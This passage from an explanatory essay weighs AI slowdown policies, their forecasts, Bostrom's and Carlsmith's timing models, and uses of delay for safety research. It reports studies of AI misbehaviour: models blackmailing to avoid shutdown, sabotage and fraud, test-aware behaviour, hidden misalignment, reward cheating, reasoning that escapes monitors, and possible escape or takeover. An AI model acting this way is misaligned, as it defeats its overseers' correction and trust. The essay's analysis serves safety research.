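| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
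| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

As in the worked example, the waiting periods delay the automation of AI research by about the length of the wait and superintelligence by more than twice that. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are not larger because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

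The six-week training delay buys far less time because Anthropic's other research went on. While the run waits, researchers keep improving their algorithms and data, and the eventual run benefits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week. In the earlier post on disclosures, Lifland warns that delaying training alone builds up unused progress in software, which companies could quickly put to use once training resumes and China could steal in the meantime. Extra weeks before a training run barely change when dangerous models arrive, but they can still be useful for security work, as they were at Anthropic.

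The AI Futures Model treats a system's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its software. More capable AI writes code faster and chooses experiments better, a skill the modellers call research taste. This speeds up software progress, which produces more capable AI. To estimate a rule's effect, the modellers restrict one input, for example by making research depend on an older model. They then compare the arrival dates with and without the restriction, and repeat this for many combinations of uncertain assumptions. Lifland reports the medians and stresses that the ranges around them are wide.

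The estimates for the 60–90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it with a series of improvements that are each too small to count. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps its wait in place throughout the period of fastest progress, although it has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

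The model's recent record is poor. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, improved the model's method for predicting the automation of coding by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They brought their dates forward but could not settle on what had gone wrong. METR would not be surprised, though, if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

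Changing a single assumption can move the results by more than any of the rules in the table. In a variant of the model, ronbodkin assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in practice, because that skill is hard to measure and train. In this version, AI first outperforms top experts at virtually every task in February 2029. If the skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste, the date moves to June 2027. A slower takeoff of this kind would also change how much time the rules buy, because each new model would speed up research less and waiting to use it would cause less delay.

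METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more research compute, and that AI's share falls below 50% when this extra compute is counted separately. If that is right, a compute cap would remove more of the acceleration than METR's estimate implies, and a waiting period would remove less.

In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both rules, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period keeps working as AI takes over more of the research.

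### A bill with both rules

California may be the first to try this combination. On 8 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose a cap on research compute and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. It applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, but it does not yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Their optimistic estimate is that it might buy about a year.

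They also found several ways around it. Both rules exempt models that took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below this limit could already be better than the larger models companies could use after waiting several months, so companies could do their research with small new models and lose little. They could also leave research to startups, which could use the newest models immediately and wouldn't count towards the cap. And because each developer could choose how to measure its own computing power, it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

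The bill's timing may be an even bigger problem. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is May 2027, a month after the rules would take effect. The other forecasters on the team expect it later that year. The bill does not require independent checks on companies' compute reports until October 2028.

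## When extra time lowers risk, and what it costs

The rules now under discussion would provide anywhere from a few days to about a year of extra time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that a delay gives society longer to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. A delay helps only if people make faster progress on those problems, relative to AI capability, than they would have without it.

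### Safety has to gain on capability

Suppose AI will become dangerous after four more years at the current pace, and making it safe would take six years of research. A rule that halves the pace of capability progress gives safety researchers eight years, so they finish with two years to spare. But if the rule also halves the pace of safety research, they get only four years' worth of work done in that time, the same as with no rule. If it slows safety research by a quarter, they finish just in time.

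If safety research moves at speed *s*, and capability moves at speed *c* and has distance *D* left to go before it becomes dangerous, then the amount of safety work done by that point is *D* × *s*/*c*. So doubling the speed of safety research helps as much as halving the speed of capability research. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should be able to say what *s* refers to and why the slowdown would reduce *c* by a larger proportion than *s*.

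A rule that leaves chips idle could fail this test, because safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. Reserving compute for safety research does better, since it can raise *s* while lowering *c*. Under either policy, if AI systems do much of the safety research, slower capability progress also means weaker research assistants. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects automated research to help a great deal, partly because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. He also points out that even AI researchers need time to do the work.

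Some useful work takes time but hardly any computing power. Legislatures need months to pass a law, and diplomats may need years to agree on a treaty. Slowing AI research does not slow this work, so almost any delay helps, as long as the work has started.

### What the next year is worth

The value of a delay also depends on how quickly the benefits of extra time diminish. If each doubling of the available time is worth the same, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is surely easier to arrange. Research often works roughly like this, because people solve the easier parts of a problem first. On this view, advocates should put most of their effort into winning a short delay.

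The picture changes if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them is disastrous. Let the chance of solving one problem after *x* years be

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10).

The chance of solving one problem, *f*, starts at 50%, and each decade halves the remaining chance of failure. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving all four is *f*⁴.

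| Years of delay | One problem solved | Gain over the decade | All four solved | Gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.06 | – |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

With one problem, the first decade is worth twice as much as the second, but with four, the second decade is worth slightly more, because early progress on one problem does little good while the other three are likely to remain unsolved. In the four-problem case, the value of an extra year rises for the first ten years and then falls. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo counts five huge problems with racing to superintelligence, including mass job loss, a third world war and AIs that nobody can control. With five problems on this curve, the value of an extra year would rise for about 13 years.

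This example is sensitive to its assumptions. If the same breakthrough would solve all four problems, they behave like one problem and the first years matter most. The formula also counts only solving all four problems as success, although a world with mass unemployment and controllable AI is much better off than one with neither problem solved. And while the curve gives a reason to want a long delay, a short one still helps, since one extra year raises the chance of solving all four problems from 6% to 8%.

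### A year or two, or many years

Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, but Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making it very small would take many years. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even counting what he calls AI companies' nebulous plans to speed up safety research with AI.

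These two statements are compatible, since a risk can fall a lot and still be far from very small. But Amodei writes in his November essay that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. Lifland notes that the essay rarely mentions international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

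Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk starts at 50%. If research halves it every year, it falls to 12.5% after two years and to 1% in less than six. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk is still about 40% after two years and takes about 37 years to reach 1%. Neither essay gives a rate. Amodei is optimistic because current models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong, which supports fast progress on similar models. It is much less clear whether the lessons carry over to a system far more capable than its developers, which is the case that worries Lifland.

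Lifland argues that the United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so a delay that long would probably require an international deal. Even the shorter delay Amodei hopes for exceeds the American lead, which MIRI's researchers estimate at roughly six months. A year-long domestic slowdown might therefore use up the whole lead before it ended, unless China also slowed down or depended on American progress.

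Time alone may not be enough. Kokotajlo estimates that a 15% risk of catastrophe would remain even after Plan A's delay of about a decade. 80,000 Hours calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

People may also die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play that game is safe.

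Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are alive now, leaving future generations out of the calculation. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching gives people longer lives on average when

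(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful version of the model lets the launch wait while safety research continues. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as *P* is falling, per year, by more than

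*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The first term is the chance of dying during the wait, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. The second is the small risk that people would have faced anyway after a good launch. With Bostrom's life expectancies, *m*₀ is 2.5% and *m*₁ about 0.07%. If safety research removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk each year, the best waiting times are as follows.

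| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 20 months | 2 years |

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research progresses slowly. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because a short delay is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting adds little safety while people continue to die if it is very slow.

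In his model, caring less about the distant future favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of a 1,400-year life, but it favours hurrying if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and allowing for this caution lengthens the waits. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the waits, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

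Bostrom writes that his model implies no particular policy by itself, since nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it have side effects. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He has some grounds for this reading, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to reach superintelligence sooner than it would arrive by default.

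### Whose lives count

The results depend heavily on disputable assumptions. Bostrom's simple model assumes a 2.5% yearly risk of death at every age, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. But Carlsmith points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. A constant 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, and so makes delay look more harmful than it is.

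Counting future generations changes the answer even more, and Carlsmith considers leaving them out a glaring moral omission. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the relevant danger of waiting is some other catastrophe that ends civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, rather than individual deaths from causes like heart disease. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for these dangers, or about 10% over a century.

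The next table starts from a 50% risk, assumes that safety research removes a tenth of it each year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple model | 19% | 9 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year during the wait | 6% | 20 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 20 years |
| Only the survival of humanity counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.9% | 38 years |

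The second row is too high, since people alive today would age during a 20-year wait and die at a rising rate. The last row assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for four decades, which Carlsmith doubts. Even so, the best wait is about four times as long when the goal is humanity's survival rather than the interests of living people. An earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also takes humanity's viewpoint and found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. It adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not always make the world safer, because the techniques could lower the risk just enough for a selfish developer to go ahead.

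Carlsmith argues that, ignoring side effects, a slowdown is worth continuing if each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to present lives and to the future. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also thinks an ideally coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years and possibly much longer.

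The same test counts against some demands for more caution. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would continue a slowdown even if the risk from misalignment were 1% or less, or until someone had something close to a proof of safety. If the remaining risk is 1% and research removes a tenth of it a year, another year of delay lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is about the same as the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause, so the delay would no longer make humanity safer, and about 60 million people would still die each year.

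### Early or late

If a delay can last only a limited time, its timing matters. The usual argument for saving the delay until AI is close to dangerous is that safety research will be most productive then. Researchers can study the system that worries them instead of guessing from weaker ones, and they can use AI to help with the research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a six-month delay would yield as much as five years of unaided work.

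In a more elaborate version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate until developers have a system capable enough to launch. Safety progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, returns to its earlier rate for several years and then becomes very slow. In a wide range of cases, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can even be worth hurrying beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

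The burst of late progress is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence that it will happen. A finished system can also do harm before its launch. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. A more capable model could do serious damage, or escape, during the pause that developers had planned to spend studying it. The extra help from AI is also worth less if researchers cannot trust it, since a misaligned model might sabotage safety research or produce work that looks better than it is.

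*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a supplement to Plan A, also discusses Plan C, one of four alternatives to Plan A. It concludes that overall risk under Plan C is probably lowest if developers accept some danger of losing control at the earlier stages, which leaves them more time to make sure they can safely hand work over to AIs later. It acknowledges that continuing to that later stage before pausing probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover. If methods for controlling AIs stop working sooner, developers could pause at the point where they might not be able to control anything smarter.

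Lifland nevertheless wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. He would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. The argument for saving a delay until later depends on the available time being fixed, like a six-month lead that a country can use only once. But if an early pause led to a deal, it would create far more time than it used.

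Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. But Carlsmith observes that the world may become more dangerous as AI approaches human level, for example because more people can make biological weapons and defences do not keep up. In that case, pausing earlier would keep the world at a safer level while safety research continued.

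If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and AI research becomes fully automated in May 2027, slowing down early differs little from slowing down late, and governments that wait for a better moment may miss it. The case for saving a limited delay for later is much stronger if full automation is several years away.

Developers can depend less on forecasts if they let tests set the length of the delay. Another version of Bostrom's model does not assume that anyone knows how risky the new system is. Developers test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe would pass nine times out of ten, so these tests catch very dangerous systems much more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. They still improve the outcome, because developers launch sooner after repeated passes and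 wait longer after failures. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### Growth, other dangers and a lost lead

A delay would most clearly harm people who lose years of medical progress. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A slowdown would not have to give up all of this progress, since it holds back only systems above some level of capability. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks the economy could still double every year during Plan A's slowdown, and that even freezing AI at its 2026 level would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. If he is right, most of the loss would fall on people who needed something only superintelligence could provide and died before it arrived.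 Carlsmith hopes that narrower or less autonomous AI could deliver many of the same benefits, but he suspects the trade-offs will be harsher than advocates of this approach expect.

A slowdown would leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer. How much that matters depends on how much safer a safe superintelligence would make the world. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after its arrival were still very dangerous, in which case reaching them sooner would be less valuable. Weaker AI could also reduce the risk from pandemics and other threats during the delay, which would make waiting less dangerous.

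Losing a lead is mainly a risk for countries that slow down while their rivals do not. Carlsmith calculates that, because algorithms keep improving, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Restrictions on compute and research would probably slow rivals down, while AI that automates research could speed them up.

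Some advocates of a slowdown dismiss this drawback, either because they think extinction is incomparably worse than dictatorship or because they doubt that anyone could control superintelligence. Carlsmith finds neither reason sufficient. If democracies regulated themselves and authoritarian governments did not, the authoritarian governments could gain permanent military and economic dominance. A deal that kept every country in its current position would avoid this in principle, but he expects that in practice many deals would shrink the leading country's lead.

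He worries most that the effort to restrain AI could itself concentrate power. Domestic regulation carries less of this risk, since an agency can forbid a dangerous model without owning one, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they do not build. No neutral international body exists to play that role. Governments might merge AI development into a single project, or let one country enforce the slowdown through military supremacy. Bostrom mentions a less obvious way something similar could happen. If a pause exempts national security, the most capable AI could move from companies to the military, with less transparency and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

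## Using the time for safety research

Under most slowdown proposals, at least part of the extra time would go to making AI safer. Researchers could study each model thoroughly before the next one replaces it. Developers could choose designs that are safer but less efficient. AI systems about as good as the best human experts could work on alignment for years before anyone built something stronger.

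Carlsmith compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to find it, and the restraint to stand still until the way is clear. A slowdown provides only the restraint, so researchers still have to find ways to make AI safe and ways to tell whether it is safe. The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging about the first task than the second.

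### Studying a model before its successor arrives

Developers cannot count on tests to reveal every serious flaw. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a model aware of its own situation might realise it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. Those delays would probably add up to more than a few months.

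Even a known flaw can take a long time to fix properly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this flaw in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time.

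The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The researchers then tried examples less like the test, in which a person faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself has nothing to gain by behaving badly. These worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, with about 1/28 as much text. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

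| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and gives its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

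Practice at resisting temptation did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer who used only the first kind of training could end up with a model that passes the test but still misbehaves elsewhere. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on temptation examples. It almost stopped blackmailing, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of the training data was among the most important parts of their work, but a company in a hurry to release its next model might stop at the first version that passes the test.

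In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When they put similarly trained models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the improvements lasted.

Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be right if some training carries over to new situations but nobody can yet reliably predict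 which. With more time, researchers could study why some training carries over, as well as look for other methods that work.

They would also need better ways to tell whether a recipe had worked. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by experimenting on models trained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, but newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. The researchers also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic, even though it scored zero on the blackmail test.

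Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help because it does not rely only on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey explains that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind. A slowdown of several years would let both teams return to the larger goal, although they might still find it too hard.

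### Safer designs that cost more

Kokotajlo expects aligned AI to carry a *safety tax*, the extra money, compute or time needed to make it safe, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, because developers would have nothing to spare for this extra work.

His main example is reasoning that people can read. Today's models work through hard problems in a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out in words. Kokotajlo likens a model on a long task to someone who keeps forgetting their thoughts and has to rely on written notes. Such a model can't easily pursue a complicated plot, because anyone who reads the notes might notice. Developers could instead let a model pass its internal representations directly from one step to the next, a design known as *neuralese*. Kokotajlo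 suggests, as a rough illustration, that this might be five times as efficient, but people could not read the reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much time a less efficient design might cost. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, and that a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes. Together these make the company's compute go 8.4 times as far each year. A design that needs *k* times as much compute then sets the company back by

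ln *k* / ln 8.4 years.

| Extra compute the safer design needs | Setback |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 4 months |
| 5 times as much | 9 months |
| 10 times as much | 13 months |

On these figures, American companies could together adopt a design that doubled their costs and still keep part of their roughly six-month lead over China, but a design that multiplied costs by five would put them behind. One company acting alone has less room, since its American rivals are often only a few months behind it. If every competitor had to bear the same added cost, none would lose its place. If AI sped up research, each design would delay companies by less time, but the lead might shrink too.

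Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, says in an interview with Reed (2026) that developers could use safer algorithms that were 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause of at least a few months. He says they would find it very hard to justify using such slow algorithms while racing at full speed.

Avoiding neuralese may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers under Plan A would have no reason to rush towards unreadable reasoning, because safety would matter more to them than winning a race. But if models write down less of their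 thinking simply because they are more capable, developers would have to counteract that too. Kokotajlo suggests redesigning the training process so that models rely more on their written reasoning.

Other improvements are less ambitious. Some of the coding tasks companies use for training are impossible to solve in the intended way, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies look for these tasks and fix or remove them, but Kokotajlo says this is not their highest priority while they are racing each other. Cleaning up the data requires no scientific breakthrough, so even a short slowdown could help.

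### Years of work by expert-level AI

Kokotajlo is more hopeful about AIs doing the research than about humans doing it alone. He imagines a billion AIs that are as good at research as people and work 100 times as fast. He thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years if they were honest and truly trying to help.

The plan is to stop at about this level because more capable AIs would be harder to align and supervise. AIs no smarter than top human experts could already make very fast progress, since they might work more than 30 times as fast as people, according to *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned.

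At first, people would give the AIs specific research tasks under close supervision, with safeguards that assume the AIs may be misaligned. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists several such tasks. AIs could build known faults into models and test ways to correct them, study how training shapes a model's behaviour, and look for weaknesses in the safeguards. They could also develop the tests researchers need for this work.

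The early research would have to make the AIs more trustworthy. Kokotajlo expects developers to find that their AIs have some vices, such as occasional dishonesty. They would then change the training, study how the AIs' behaviour and internal workings changed, and try again. He is optimistic that a couple of years of heavy investment would produce AIs that are honest and work hard at the tasks people give them, along with a good understanding of how training made them so. Nobody could be sure that the AIs would stay honest in situations very different from the tests, but people could use them for research without expecting sabotage.

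Judging the research is difficult because some of the most important questions have no quick test. An experiment can show whether a training method reduces blackmail in today's models, but not whether an argument about superintelligence is sound. The roadmap proposes testing the AIs' judgement on questions that people have already answered. Experts could compare an AI's work with research that nobody has published yet. They could also remove an idea from a model's knowledge, or train a model on material that omits the idea, and see whether the model rediscovers it.

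Developers could train the AIs on some of these tests and keep others, from different areas of research, to check whether good judgement carries over. The tests would have to be very accurate, because otherwise the AIs could learn to get good marks instead of doing good research. This approach also fails if an AI deliberately performs well in tests and badly in real use, so researchers have to deal with that deception separately.

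People could check only a tiny part of the work directly. A billion AIs at 100 times human speed would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human research every year. If checking took only a thousandth as much effort as the research, it would still occupy 100 million people full-time. People could skip most of the dead ends and let AIs check each other's work, but they would then be relying on AI judgement for the checks too. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck. After that, smarter AIs would not speed up the research, because people would have to understand the results before letting the AIs go further. Extra years would give human reviewers time to catch up.

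At some point, people might let AIs do almost all the work of developing their successors, manage other dangers and make strategic decisions. Redwood Research calls this *deferring* to AIs and sets several conditions for doing it safely:

- the AIs are not secretly working against the people who rely on them;
- they try to do a good job even on long, open-ended tasks that nobody can check;
- they have good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent;
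- they accept correction from people, who keep control of decisions about long-term values, such as how to govern the Earth.

The AIs would not have to meet these conditions perfectly. If they were good enough, they could make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors could do the same for the next generation. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this is possible but does not know how hard it would be to build the first AIs that are good enough. Starting with AIs that fell short could lead to catastrophe. People could reduce this risk by relying on AIs for only some kinds of work at first while, for example, still making the strategic choices themselves.

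Redwood Research estimates in a post that after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps one month over rivals. This estimate excludes the risk of a bad start. The post mainly considers what to do in a rush, but it says that rushing poses huge risks and more time would be much better.

The alignment roadmap gives a much bleaker estimate for a similar plan with less time. It assumes a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, whereas Plan A would allow years, and it describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. It also predicts that real companies would do worse, by increasing capabilities too quickly and gradually coming to rely on AI without deciding to.

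Once people could trust the AIs, they would ask them for systems with stronger guarantees. Astral Codex Ten expresses the hope that today's systems could be replaced with more mathematical ones that can be proven to be aligned, or at least to accept correction. Kokotajlo thinks such a solution probably exists.

According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail much earlier, when people approve AIs that only seem aligned. Everything after that point depends on trusting those AIs, so more research by them would not correct the mistake. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the plan's authors also concedes that making AIs competent enough at philosophical questions may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. The author responds that under Plan A many people would have years to work with AIs of roughly human level.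 That should help people notice bad reasoning, but it does not guarantee that they will agree on what good reasoning looks like. Kokotajlo believes alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A really well, but he expects that in reality people will not solve it in time.

### Whether research would stall in a pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, she thought that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confused researchers, and she gave Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one example. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and even described something like the direction of modern research.

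Belrose also expected governments to make safety researchers seek approval in case their work made models more capable, which would slow the research. The effect depends on how a government writes the rules. For example, a cap that counted such projects as capability research would limit them, while reserving a share of compute for safety could speed them up.

Amodei largely agrees with Belrose that researchers in 2023 needed more advanced models, but he thinks today's models give them enough to study. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as autonomous agents. Researchers also do not always need the newest model, because work on older models can help with newer ones. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, which belonged to Anthropic's leading model family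 the year before, and the company has used their methods in every production model since Opus 4.5.

Belrose's argument still applies to dangers that appear only in more capable models. Nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before one exists, and results from weaker models may not hold for it. This is a bigger problem for a complete freeze than for a slowdown in which capabilities rise in steps, since the slowdown would give researchers time to study a more advanced model at each step. Plan A would take them as far as expert-level AI, but they would still have to predict what happens beyond human level from systems at or below it.

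Irving considers this last gap the main weakness in AI companies' plans, which he describes as a mixture of training models to have good character, getting models to help supervise themselves as they become more capable, and watching them closely for bad behaviour. He told Reed that the mixture could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects an important change once models surpass their human supervisors.

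His caution comes partly from an earlier project. Around 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did this fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry as well, but the good behaviour did not carry over, and it readily wrote racist poems.

Irving recalls that he and Amodei were already arguing about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. In his account, Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as developers made it more capable. Kutasov and colleagues' results give Amodei's side some support, because training on advice did improve behaviour in quite different situations. But the researchers lack systematic evidence about how their methods work as models grow more capable, which is what Irving and Amodei disagree about. Developers also may not be able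 to undo a serious alignment failure, whereas in ordinary AI research they can try again if an experiment produces a weak model.

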